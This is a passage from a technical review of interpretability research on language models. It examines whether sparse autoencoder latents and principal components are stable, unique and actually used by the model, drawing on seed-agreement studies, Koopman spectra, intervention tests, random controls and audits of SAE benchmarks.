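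These results are better evidence for archetypal SAEs than their stability is, although they do not isolate the effect of the hull constraint. Cluster centres may already lie close to class directions, and neither paper ran these benchmarks on a plain SAE that started from the same centres. The evidence also comes from image models, where features can be checked against known classes. Comparable evidence for perpendicular axes in language models would be a set of independently known features that turned out to be perpendicular. The superposition hypothesis predicts that at least some features will not be perpendicular whenever a model has more features than dimensions.

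## Whether uniqueness shows that the model uses a direction

The uniqueness of principal components is almost no evidence that a model uses them, though it may look like evidence. Disagreement between SAE runs rules out some claims about SAE features, but fewer than it may seem to.

### The argument from disagreement

The case against treating an SAE dictionary as the list of a model's features is as follows:

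1. True features do not depend on the method of looking for them, so procedures that return the full list must agree.
2. SAE runs that differ only in their seed disagree.
3. Therefore, no single SAE dictionary is the list of true features.

The opening premise states what many researchers want "feature" to mean. The forum post *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* proposes a stricter standard, under which features must be a property of the model's weights and recognisable without the full dataset. Neither principal components nor SAE latents meet that standard, because both change with the corpus.

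The premises show only that at most one of two disagreeing dictionaries can be the true list. The rest of the argument depends on seeds being arbitrary, which makes every run equally likely to produce the true list. If nine runs all differ, the chance that a particular one is the true list is at most one in nine, and for the 96 GPT-2 runs of Gerasimov and colleagues it is at most one in 96.

The conclusion applies to complete lists of features. Many individual latents could still be true features, especially those that recur in every run. There may also be no true complete list.

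### A larger list, a shared subspace or several levels of detail

Paulo and Belrose's data do not fit a simple defense of SAE features, in which the true list of features is much longer than any dictionary and each run finds a random part of it. If every run drew 32,768 features at random from one list, an overlap of 42% would imply a list of about 78,000. Almost all of a run's latents would then recur in at least one of the other eight runs, but about 35% of the latents in their data did not.

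A list with common and rare features fits better. Suppose every run finds the same common features, which fill 38% of the dictionary, and fills the other 62% at random from a pool of rarer ones. Both measurements come out right if each rare feature turns up in 7% of runs. The pool would then contain about 290,000 features and the full list about 300,000, nine times the size of the dictionary. (This treats 42% as typical of all pairs of runs.)

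Many latents that appear in only one run are interpretable, as we would expect if the other runs had missed a real feature. The effect of dictionary size is harder to reconcile with a fixed list of features, because larger dictionaries should cover more of the list and eventually agree more across runs. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries agree less, and conclude that SAEs "seem to diverge, rather than converge, with increasing scale". This does not refute the reply, because larger dictionaries might just be learning ever rarer features.

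Even if the true list is longer, merging the runs may not recover it. In example A with two active latents, one run can return $g_1, g_2, g_3$ and another $-g_1, -g_2, -g_3$, both with zero error. The merged dictionary then has six directions, three of them wrong. Gerasimov and colleagues merged latents from many GPT-2 runs, removed duplicates and built new SAEs from the stable ones. After further tuning, the new SAEs that explained more variance also had more reproducible latents on average. This suggests that latents can be more stable without worse reconstruction, but it does not show whether the unstable latents were rare features or mistakes.

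Another reply is that the runs agree on a true subspace and only choose different axes in it. If a model represents the days of the week as a circle, the plane of that circle may be the feature, and correct procedures only have to agree on the plane. Unstable latents in GPT-2 tend to lie in the same region in every run, although that region covers more than half of the dimensions. But the choice of axes is harmless only if the model uses all axes in the subspace in the same way. If a neuron in a later layer responds to one direction in the plane, that direction affects the model's computation even if no SAE run finds it.

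*PhysSAE* (2026) takes a similar view of networks trained to solve physics equations. Matched latents from SAEs trained with different seeds had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35, which the paper interprets as "different but equally valid decompositions of the same latent space". Similar reconstruction error would not make them equally valid accounts of what the network computes. The paper also reports that its measure of where causal effects are concentrated was stable across seeds of the physics networks. That measure would have to be stable across SAE seeds to show that the SAEs are interchangeable.

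The remaining reply is that features at several levels of detail are all real. Chanin and colleagues give the example of a "math" latent that splits into "algebra" and "geometry" in a larger dictionary. Similar differences could arise between seeds. If an SAE has room for three latents, one run might learn "algebra", "geometry" and "sport", and another "math", "football" and "tennis". The runs share no latents, yet both describe the same subjects correctly.

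That explanation is incomplete, because it implies that every unmatched latent either combines latents from the other run or is part of one, and absorbed latents do neither. Chanin and colleagues therefore describe the splitting of hierarchical features as not robust.

These replies change what would count as a true feature, so a reproducibility test should compare merged dictionaries, subspaces or whole hierarchies, depending on the reply. None of them shows that a single dictionary is a complete list of features.

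### Unique, stable and wrong

Principal components agree between runs, but this does not show that they are true features. Even if correct procedures must agree, an incorrect procedure can also give the same result on every run, and an example with only two features is enough to show this.

Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be unit vectors 60° apart, so that their cosine similarity is 0.5. Each activation is $x = a_1g_1 + a_2g_2$, where the coefficients are independent and have variance 1. The covariance matrix is $C = g_1g_1^\top + g_2g_2^\top$, and

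$$C(g_1+g_2) = 1.5\,(g_1+g_2), \qquad C(g_1-g_2) = 0.5\,(g_1-g_2).$$

PC1 therefore lies along the sum of the features and PC2 along their difference, with eigenvalues of 1.5 and 0.5. The components are unique, and the eigenvalue gap of 1 makes them easy to reproduce. Even if each feature were active on only 1% of tokens, a million independent tokens would be enough to estimate both components to within about 0.35°. But PC1 is 30° from each feature and PC2 is 60° from each (ignoring sign), so PCA recovers neither feature.

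The usual matching threshold of 0.7 would hide half of this failure, because PC1 has a cosine similarity of 0.87 with each feature and would count as a match for either one. For any two such features with cosine similarity $c > 0$, PC1 has a similarity of $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$ with each, which is always above 0.7. The eigenvalue gap is $2c$, so the components become more stable as the features overlap more.

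The error matters when someone edits the model. Suppose only the first feature is active, with value 1, so that $x = g_1$. Removing PC1 leaves

$$g_1 - \tfrac12(g_1+g_2) = \tfrac12 g_1 - \tfrac12 g_2 .$$

The edit halves the first feature and introduces a negative amount of the second, which was not active at all.

More data cannot correct the mistake, because two perpendicular features along $g_1+g_2$ and $g_1-g_2$, with variances 1.5 and 0.5, would produce the same covariance matrix. PCA would return the same directions as before, but in that case they would be correct. Agreement between samples is therefore equally likely in both cases and is not evidence for either.

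PCA would recover the features $g_i$ if they were orthogonal, their coefficients were uncorrelated and their variances $\sigma_i^2$ were distinct. The covariance matrix would then be $\sum_i \sigma_i^2\, g_ig_i^\top$, and every $g_i$ would be an eigenvector with its own eigenvalue. These conditions are also necessary for PCA to identify the whole set, because its components are always orthogonal, their coordinates are always uncorrelated, and it could recover features with equal variances only by chance. Superposition violates orthogonality, and features such as "dog" and "labrador" have correlated coefficients.

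The argument from disagreement also applies to PCA. Changing the sample of tokens or the coordinates can change PC1, and two analyses that return different components cannot both have found the complete list of directions the model uses.

### A spectrum that belongs to the computation

Dhor and Chen look for something unique in how the model transforms its activations from layer to layer. A single layer's covariance matrix does not describe this transformation. They treat depth as time, so each layer moves a token's residual stream one step forward. The step is nonlinear, but the Koopman operator, from dynamical systems theory, turns it into a linear one.

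Take a state with two numbers, $a$ and $b$, that one layer changes to

$$a' = 0.9a, \qquad b' = 0.5b + a^2 .$$

No $2\times2$ matrix can do this, because of the square. But if we also keep track of $a^2$, its next value is $0.81a^2$, and the three quantities evolve linearly:

$$\begin{pmatrix} a \\ b \\ a^2 \end{pmatrix}' = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.81 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} a \\ b \\ a^2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

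The Koopman operator takes any function of the current state and gives its value one step later. It is linear for any system, because advancing the sum of two functions gives the sum of the advanced functions. If a finite list of functions is closed under this step, as $a$, $b$ and $a^2$ are, a matrix $A$ completely describes how the operator acts on them. The eigenvectors of $A$ are the Koopman modes, and its eigenvalues (the spectrum) determine whether each mode grows, decays or rotates with depth. To apply this to a language model, Dhor and Chen treat the attention output as an external input and estimate $A$ by least squares.

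Replacing the functions with invertible mixtures of themselves changes $A$ to $TAT^{-1}$, which has the same eigenvalues, so the spectrum doesn't depend on coordinates the way principal components do. Dhor and Chen prove that the eigenvalues can be estimated from $M$ samples, apart from their order, with an error proportional to $M^{-1/2}$, and that no estimator can improve on this rate. The measured rate was close to the prediction on Qwen3-8B-Base, but the exponents for their main list of functions were only −0.29 on GPT-2 small and −0.33 on Gemma 2 2B. At −0.29, halving the error takes about eleven times as many samples instead of the predicted four.

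The spectrum still depends on some of the researcher's choices. The functions that Dhor and Chen use are only approximately closed, and the linear prediction of the next layer had an error of 15% to 30% of the target's size. The attention output isn't really external either, since the model computes it from the residual stream. It is reasonable either to keep or to remove the part of that output that the current state predicts, but removing it shifted the eigenvalues by five to nine times the difference between two halves of the data.

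Dhor and Chen also tried to use the spectrum to recognise similar models. The test separated every pair of models from different families, but it also separated every pair of Pythia-160M models that differed only in their training seed. They attribute this to fitting the functions separately for each model.

### Why Koopman modes and principal components differ

In the small example, the modes for the eigenvalues 0.5 and 0.81 are $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,0.31)$, which are 17° apart. Principal components are always perpendicular, so they cannot include both.

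The general theorem uses the same idea. A matrix is normal if it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors. Principal components are perpendicular, so if every principal component of the function values were a Koopman mode, $A$ would be normal. If $A$ is not normal, at least one principal component is therefore not a mode. The condition number of the matrix of unit eigenvectors is one measure of how far $A$ is from normal, and it is 1 when the eigenvectors are perpendicular. Dhor and Chen measured 79 for GPT-2 small, 38 for Gemma 2 2B and 495 for Qwen3-8B-Base. They conclude that the "identifiable object" and the "legible object" are different.

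The theorem does not quantify how different the two sets are. Dhor and Chen construct a family of $2\times2$ systems in which the angle between PC2 and the nearest mode approaches 90°, reaching 89.7° at a condition number of about 500. In the same family, however, PC1 moves closer to both modes as the condition number grows. Whether the modes are perpendicular depends on the coordinates, although the eigenvalues do not. Rewriting the functions in terms of the modes makes the modes perpendicular, so non-normality results partly from the researcher's choice of coordinates.

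Dhor and Chen state that the theorem predicts a difference between the sets but not which set is better. The theorem also assumes simplified inputs and applies to the enlarged list of functions, whereas their experiments use principal components of the raw activations.

One of these experiments used indirect-object identification, a standard test for GPT-2 small. After text such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop. Tom gave a drink to", the model should predict "Anna". The logit difference is the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the other name, and it averaged 3.23 over 4,096 prompts. Dhor and Chen removed different sets of directions at layer 9 and measured how much of this difference disappeared.

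| Directions removed | Principal components | Koopman modes | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60% | 25% | At most 7% |
| 32 | 67% | 41% | At most 7% |

The modes matter more than random directions but clearly less than principal components. They also did not identify the attention heads known to perform the task. With 96 of the 128 modes, the alignment with the heads that copy the correct name was 0.26, compared with 0.125 for random subspaces and a target of 0.8.

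The choice of modes was not reproducible either. Dhor and Chen selected the 16 modes that contributed most to the task in each independent sample, and the subspaces these modes spanned had a median agreement of only 0.29. Well-determined eigenvalues therefore do not guarantee a reproducible choice of modes.

PCA's advantage does not show that its components are true features. In the two-feature example, removing PC1 disturbs both features although it equals neither, and removing eight high-variance components could disturb many features at once. The advantage also depends on how far ahead the effect is measured. When Dhor and Chen used a few directions at one layer to predict the activation at a later one, PCA stayed ahead of the modes, but its lead fell from 0.48 one layer ahead to 0.12 nine layers ahead. (On this scale, 0 is the best possible prediction from that number of directions and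 1 is the result for a random subspace.)

### Whether the instability of SAEs is structural

Dhor and Chen also use their theory to explain why SAE runs disagree. Their guarantee requires the functions to be closed under the step to the next layer. SAEs are trained for sparse reconstruction at a single layer, without regard to the next one, so their latents generally aren't closed. They conclude that the variation between runs is structural and that tuning cannot remove it.

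Closure is only part of a sufficient condition for identifiability, so a dictionary whose latents are not closed may still be identifiable. Example A is such a case if the active feature can take any value between 0.5 and 1.5 and the next layer squares the length of every activation. An SAE with three latents, one of them active at a time, still has only one exact dictionary. But the new latent values are the squares of the old ones, and no linear combination of the old values can reproduce them, so the latents are not closed.

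The guarantee also applies only to eigenvalues, which stay the same under any invertible mixing of the latents. Two SAEs whose codes are invertible mixtures of each other would have the same spectrum even if none of their latents matched. Enforcing closure could therefore stabilise the spectrum without stabilising the features.

Dhor and Chen trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with a penalty for departures from closure. At a moderate strength, the distance between spectra from two halves of the data fell by 41%, but the average similarity between latents from different seeds also fell, from 0.53 to 0.43. The share of live latents dropped from 77% to 58%, which may explain part of the lower similarity. These results support their account of the spectrum, but they are not evidence that enforcing closure makes latents more stable across seeds.

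They also tested whether ordinary SAEs are unusually far from closure. When they chose the most frequently active latents, the SAE's departure from closure was two to three times as large as that of their own list of functions. When they chose latents by variance instead, it was 0.70 times as large. They had specified in advance that the expected ordering should hold in at least 80% of 75 comparisons, but it held in 49%.

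Some instability may still be structural in a different sense if the SAE's objective has tied optima, as in example B. Dhor and Chen's argument does not establish that a real SAE's objective has them.

### Whether a single list of features exists

All of this assumes that there is a true list of features to find. Lewis Smith doubts this in *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). He accepts the weak claim that models represent some variables as directions, for which there is considerable evidence, but does not accept the strong claim that they represent everything this way. If they did, and each direction had a single meaning that people could understand, a large enough list of features would completely describe the model.

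His first doubt is about which concepts count as simple. It is unclear whether "dog" is one concept or a compound of breeds, and whether "greyhound" is simpler or more complex than "dog". The world may have no natural division into basic concepts for a model to learn. A longer list of features can also fail to capture the underlying concepts, as when an SAE learns a feature for each combination of colour and shape instead of separate features for colours and shapes.

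Smith also argues that a variable can have a clear function without having a meaning in terms of the input or output. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter stands for nothing in the text the program processes. Labelling latents by the texts that activate them would probably miss such variables. Even when a latent is readable, its label may not describe its role. In small Pythia models, Smith found latents that tracked whether a noun was singular or plural in one type of sentence, but many of them looked more specialised when judged by the texts that activated them most.

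Smith's most radical point comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can know something without representing it explicitly. A chess program might store a rule for how knights move, or it might have many small mechanisms that together produce legal knight moves. On Dennett's account, the second program knows the rule even though no direction represents it. Smith argues that explicit representation has to stop somewhere, because something must eventually act on the representations.

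One reader objected that existing methods cannot distinguish a model with no complete list of features from one whose features people cannot interpret. Smith replied that a mechanism with a clear function that is hard to describe in terms of directions would be evidence against a complete list. He also argued that if the strong claim were true, sufficiently wide or well-tuned SAEs should converge on the true features, and that he knew of no evidence for this even in toy models. He was too pessimistic about toy models, because SAEs with the right settings have recovered known features in several synthetic tests. His challenge is still fair for language models, where agreement between seeds has fallen as dictionaries grew.

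In a later review of the essay, Smith writes that he should have said more confidently that the hypothesis is wrong. He thinks the belief that SAE features are the model's real variables is much less common now, and he values SAEs as approximations and tools for exploration. He considers the claim that models compute mainly with directions, which need not be interpretable, more defensible but still doubtful.

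If Smith is right, there is no true list, so the premise that correct procedures must agree on it doesn't apply. But disagreement between runs doesn't show that he is right, because poorly optimised runs would disagree even if a true list existed.

Paulo and Belrose take a more practical view, describing feature discovery as a search for useful ways to divide the activation space into categories, which researchers can then divide further. On this view, two different dictionaries can both be good. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, leaves open whether true features exist, but warns that instability limits mechanistic claims based on individual latents. It recommends reporting seed stability alongside reconstruction loss.

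Song and colleagues treat consistency as a requirement that comes before completeness or atomicity. They argue that a latent that recurs across runs is more likely to be a stable abstraction learned from the data than an accident of one run. Consistency matters most when an SAE's training data are private, because outsiders cannot check an explanation against the text. They also found that latents with more similar directions had more similar explanations. But the model need not use a stable abstraction learned from the data, as PC1 in the two-feature example shows.

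A claim that a model lacks some feature is especially hard to support, because it depends on the dictionary being complete. If a rare feature turns up in 7% of runs, as estimated earlier, even nine dictionaries together would miss it about half the time.

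## Tests of use by intervention and by random controls

A direction can recur in every run without affecting the model's output. To test whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the activation along that direction and measure how the output changes.

### What counts as evidence of use

If intervening on a direction changes the output, that is only weak evidence that the model uses the direction, because almost any large disturbance changes the output. The effect should match the direction's label and not affect other behaviour. Removing a "French" direction, for example, should make a model worse at French but not at arithmetic. It should also have more effect than a matched control, such as a change of the same size in a random direction.

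Matching the size of the change is especially important when comparing principal components with random directions. Removing a direction from centred activations reduces their squared length by, on average, the variance along that direction. Suppose activations in 768 dimensions have a total variance of 768, and PC1 has a variance of 50. A random direction has a variance of about 1, so removing it reduces the squared length by about one-fiftieth as much as removing PC1. This difference may explain part of the advantage of principal components over random directions in the indirect-object test on GPT-2.

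The result of an intervention also depends on the replacement value. Replacing a direction's value with one from another token, called resampling, tests whether the model uses the differences between tokens. Setting the value to zero also tests whether the model depends on the constant part. For example, if a direction has the value 10 on every token, its variance is zero and resampling changes nothing, but setting the value to zero could still ruin the output, as it does with massive activations.

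Removing a single SAE latent can overstate or understate its importance. If latents cancel each other, as those around PC1 do, each one looks more important than it is. If two latents carry the same information and later layers need only one of them, removing either one alone has no effect, so both look unimportant. Removing the whole group avoids both errors, provided the researcher knows which latents belong to it.

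### Why high variance does not imply a large effect

Let $s$ be some output of the model, such as its score for one word, and let $g$ be the gradient of $s$ with respect to the activation. If $g$ is roughly constant, removing a unit direction $v$ with variance $\lambda$ from centred activations changes $s$ by an average squared amount of

$$\mathbb{E}(\Delta s)^2 \approx (g^\top v)^2\,\lambda .$$

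PCA ranks directions by their variance $\lambda$ and ignores $g^\top v$, the model's sensitivity to each direction. If PC1 has variance 100 and sensitivity 0.01, and PC2 has variance 1 and sensitivity 1, PCA ranks PC1 first even though its effect is 0.01 and PC2's is 1.

Braun and colleagues found a case like this in GPT-2 small. Before layer 10, PC1 points almost exactly along the massive activations at the first token. When they resampled the activations along PC1 at every later position, the KL divergence between the original and new output probabilities was only 0.01 (zero means no change), lower than for any of the next 29 components. The test left out the first position, which supplies most of PC1's variance, so it does not rule out an effect of PC1 there.

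### Recovery of known features

SAE researchers usually judge a dictionary by its reconstruction error and a few benchmark scores. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether an SAE can score well without learning the true features. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation a sum of about 20 of them. They gave every SAE 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active latents, to match the data.

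When all features were equally frequent, TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU SAEs (a JumpReLU latent is active only above a learned threshold) recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. The BatchTopK SAE had a direction with cosine similarity above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 features.

In a more realistic version, the most common feature was active on about one activation in 16 and the rarest on about one in 300,000. All four SAE types explained about 71% of the variance, even though TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%. The SAEs mainly found the most common features, and with these frequencies, the most common 8% account for about 55% of the variance.

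The features are unusually crowded. The quantity $k\log(n/k)$ from the compressed-sensing rule is 101 here for 100 dimensions, compared with 355 for 768 dimensions in the earlier SAE example. TopK still succeeded when the features had equal frequencies, so their directions could be found from the data. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this success to TopK's strict limit on the number of active latents for each activation. TopK also did best on SynthSAEBench, a set of synthetic activations with correlated features.

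### SAEs with frozen random parts

Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with some components frozen at, or kept close to, their random starting values. These SAEs had 73,728 latents, with about 160 active per token. In one baseline, they froze the decoder at random directions and trained the encoder. In another, they froze a random encoder and trained the decoder. In a third, the "soft-frozen" decoder, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.

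The table gives their results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12, averaged over three seeds. Probing measures how accurately a classifier detects a concept from the best one or five latents, and random guessing scores 0.5.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
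| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The causal editing test, RAVEL, transfers latent values from one word to another. After a transfer from "Tokyo" to "Paris", the model should output Japan as the country for Paris but still output French as its language. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the others.

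Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The interpretability score measures how well a language model can predict a latent's activity from a written description. But the probing and editing figures come from different baselines, and no single baseline matched the trained SAE on every measure. Across three layers in two models, trained SAEs scored significantly higher in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. The remaining comparisons are weak evidence of equality because there were only three seeds.

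The editing scores should also be compared with 0.5 rather than 0. An edit that changes nothing should score about 0.5, because it fails to change the target fact but preserves all the others. By that standard, the fully frozen decoder barely works at layer 12. At layer 19, the trained SAE scored 0.51 and the frozen baselines about 0.49, so the test does not show that any of them works.

The soft-frozen decoder is the more serious challenge, though it is less random than its name suggests. If $r$ is a latent's random start and $f$ is a feature direction perpendicular to it, the latent can move to

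$$w = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f ,$$

which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. The best of 73,728 random directions in this space would typically reach only about 0.09. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has essentially no chance of lying within 0.8 of any random start, but a partial alignment may be enough for editing. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, the highest possible similarity with such a feature fell to 0.31, yet the editing score fell only to 0.68. RAVEL learns which latents to transfer, so many poorly aligned latents may do the job together.

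If latents from two soft-frozen runs have perpendicular random starts and both move as far as they can towards the same feature, their cosine similarity is only 0.36, well below the usual threshold of 0.7. Two such SAEs would probably share almost no latents, even though each can edit facts as well as a fully trained SAE. By contrast, SAEs with a fully frozen decoder and a common start agree perfectly between runs but have almost no success at editing.

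### SAEs trained on random models

Another control randomises the language model instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In many settings, the automated interpretability scores were similar for trained and random models. Scores were near chance in a control that gave every occurrence of a token a new random input vector. The gap between trained and random models was narrower for the larger models.

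The sparsity of text can explain much of this, since each passage contains only a few of the possible words and topics. A random network can preserve that sparsity, because multiplying by a matrix changes the dictionary but not the sparse code. Heap and colleagues also found in toy experiments that random nonlinear layers can make their inputs look sparser.

The latents in random models, however, tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens at every depth, while those in trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a high average interpretability score does not show that SAEs have learned anything from training, not that they learn nothing from it.

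The stable latents that Gerasimov and colleagues found in GPT-2 passed a similar control, since they mostly disappeared when the weights were random. This suggests that the latents reflect something the model learned, but the model could have learned it without using those particular directions.

### The reliability of SAE benchmarks

Small differences between an SAE and a control mean little if the benchmark is noisy. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests. Chanin ran each test five times on one published SAE with different evaluation seeds, and calculated how far apart two single-run scores must be for the difference to be reliable. He also trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench and correlated their scores with how closely their latents matched the true features.

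| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference | Rank correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 | 0.70 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 | Not testable |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 | Not testable |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 500 latents | 0.345 | 0.039 | 0.60 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 | 0.65 |
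| Spurious correlation removal, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.086 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing tracked true quality reasonably well, but the 0.03 difference between trained SAEs and those with frozen decoders is too small to detect reliably from one score each. Averaging over three seeds helps, but the difference is still close to the test's detection limit. A version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of 5 was the most reliable test in the audit.

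The two tests that did worst both set latents to zero. Targeted probe perturbation checks whether removing latents for one class damages a classifier for that class more than classifiers for other classes. With 10 latents removed, its correlation with true quality was about zero, and with 500, its score fell as SAEs trained for longer. Spurious correlation removal checks whether removing latents can correct a biased classifier. With 10 latents removed, it ranked 11 of the 35 trained SAEs above a perfect dictionary with perfect codes. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both tests. Even reliable versions would reveal little about whether the language model uses the latents, because they measure the effect on a separate classifier rather than on the model's output.

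RAVEL measures the model's output, and repeated evaluations of one SAE gave nearly the same score. That consistency alone does not validate RAVEL, and synthetic activations cannot be used to validate it because the test requires a real language model.

### Training on the model's output

The objective can also take use into account from the start. Braun and colleagues' end-to-end SAEs replace the activation with the SAE's output, run the remaining layers and compare the final probabilities $\hat y$ with the original ones $y$:

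$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat y, y) + \phi\,\|z\|_1 .$$

An end-to-end SAE is trained to preserve the language model's output, with the model's weights fixed. A direction that does not affect the output is therefore of no use to it, however much variance that direction has. At layer 6 of GPT-2 small, a standard SAE needed 69 active latents per token and an end-to-end SAE needed 28 for the same loss of predictive performance. The standard SAE was therefore using much of its capacity to represent information with little effect on the output.

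Preserving the output does not determine the latents' directions. For example, suppose the activation is always $(a, 0)$ with $a$ positive, and a later layer outputs the larger of the two coordinates. A latent along $(1,0)$ with value $a$ gives the right output at an L1 penalty of $a$. A latent along $(0,1)$ with the same value gives the same output at the same penalty, although the model's own activations never vary in that direction. Training with two different seeds could therefore produce perpendicular latents with exactly the same loss.

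Similar ties may explain why purely end-to-end SAEs were unstable across seeds. Penalizing changes in later layers made the latents similar again. In the example, this penalty would rule out $(0,1)$ if any later layer kept the coordinates apart. On GPT-2, the SAE with this penalty needed 37 active latents and reduced performance slightly less than the standard SAE did. It also had fewer near-duplicates. The standard SAE had separate latents for "by" in phrases such as "led by" and "issued by", while the SAE with the penalty used broader latents for the word.

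At layer 10, this SAE reconstructed PC1 more accurately where PC1 had more effect on the output. The correlation between the original and reconstructed values along PC1 was 0.996 at the first token and only 0.262 elsewhere. The standard SAE reconstructed PC1 accurately at all tokens, because squared error counts all variance equally.

End-to-end training takes 2 to 3.5 times as long, and its features matter only in the sense that they help preserve the model's predictions on the training text, which is the training objective. Later methods change the objective in other ways. For example, Jacobian SAEs (2025), cited by Heap and colleagues, aim to make the computation sparse as well as the activations.

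### Comparing principal components with SAE latents

Few studies directly compare SAE latents with principal components, and they don't all use the same kind of PCA. In one, summarised by Braun and colleagues, Cunningham and colleagues changed activations along different directions and found that the output was more sensitive to SAE features than to principal components. This result favours intervening on SAE latents, but it does not contradict the large effect of principal components in the indirect-object test, which did not include SAE latents.

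PCA's ordering by variance can be a handicap for probing. In the multilingual study, the high-variance components were nearly useless for identifying a word's language in several models. Chanin cites work by Kantamneni and colleagues in which classifiers trained on SAE latents did worse than ordinary logistic regression. That result concerns SAE latents as classifier inputs and does not compare them with principal components.

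In steering, which means pushing an activation in some direction to change what the model writes, "PCA" often refers to a method that uses labels. *EasySteer* (2025), a steering framework, applies PCA to activations from pairs of texts, one with a property and one without. One variant subtracts each pair's midpoint first, and another uses the differences within pairs. These variants can give completely different directions. Suppose the differences are $(2,1)$ and $(2,-1)$, so the property lies along the horizontal axis. Subtracting midpoints gives PC1 along that axis. If PCA on the differences subtracts their average, as standard PCA does, only $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$ remain, and PC1 is vertical. *EasySteer* also uses the labels to choose the sign of PC1, since the opposite sign would steer the model away from the property.

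*LangFIR* (2026), a method for steering the language a model writes in, uses a baseline closer to ordinary PCA. The baseline projects activations onto the leading principal components of text in the target language. Someone still has to choose that text, so even if the baseline steered well, this would not show that the leading components of general text are useful for steering.

Labels matter just as much for SAEs. An earlier study found that SAEs did worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a steering benchmark. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used the tags on Stack Exchange posts to choose and label latents in Gemma 2, then held the chosen latent at a fixed value on every token. Their SAEs steered almost as well as LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights, but worse than prompting. Because they also filtered latents by their estimated effect on the output,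 the result shows that some latents steer well, but not that a typical one does.

Xie (2025) compared steering with a single SAE latent to steering with the average difference between two sets of activations in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference in Language Model Steering*. The latent did better on mathematical reasoning and equally well on IF-Eval, a test of following instructions. Steering with the latent at a constant strength often produced repetitive text, so Xie reduced the strength from token to token.

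Successful steering along a direction is limited evidence that the model uses that direction. In the example with two coordinates, pushing the activation far enough along $(0,1)$ would change the output, even though the model never varies that coordinate itself. A convincing test has to keep the activation within the range the model normally produces, and steering with large fixed values may push it outside that range.

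None of these studies relates stability to causal effect for both SAEs and PCA on the same activations. Delisle and Tan measured stability and the effect of removing latents in the same SAEs, but compared those SAEs with PCA only on reconstruction. A full comparison would compute principal components and train several SAEs on separate halves of the documents, and record how often each direction recurs. It would then resample activations along each direction and compare the effect with that of random directions of equal variance. If stable directions had larger and more specific effects than unstable ones of the same variance, stability would be evidence that the model uses them. The result might differ between principal components and SAE latents.
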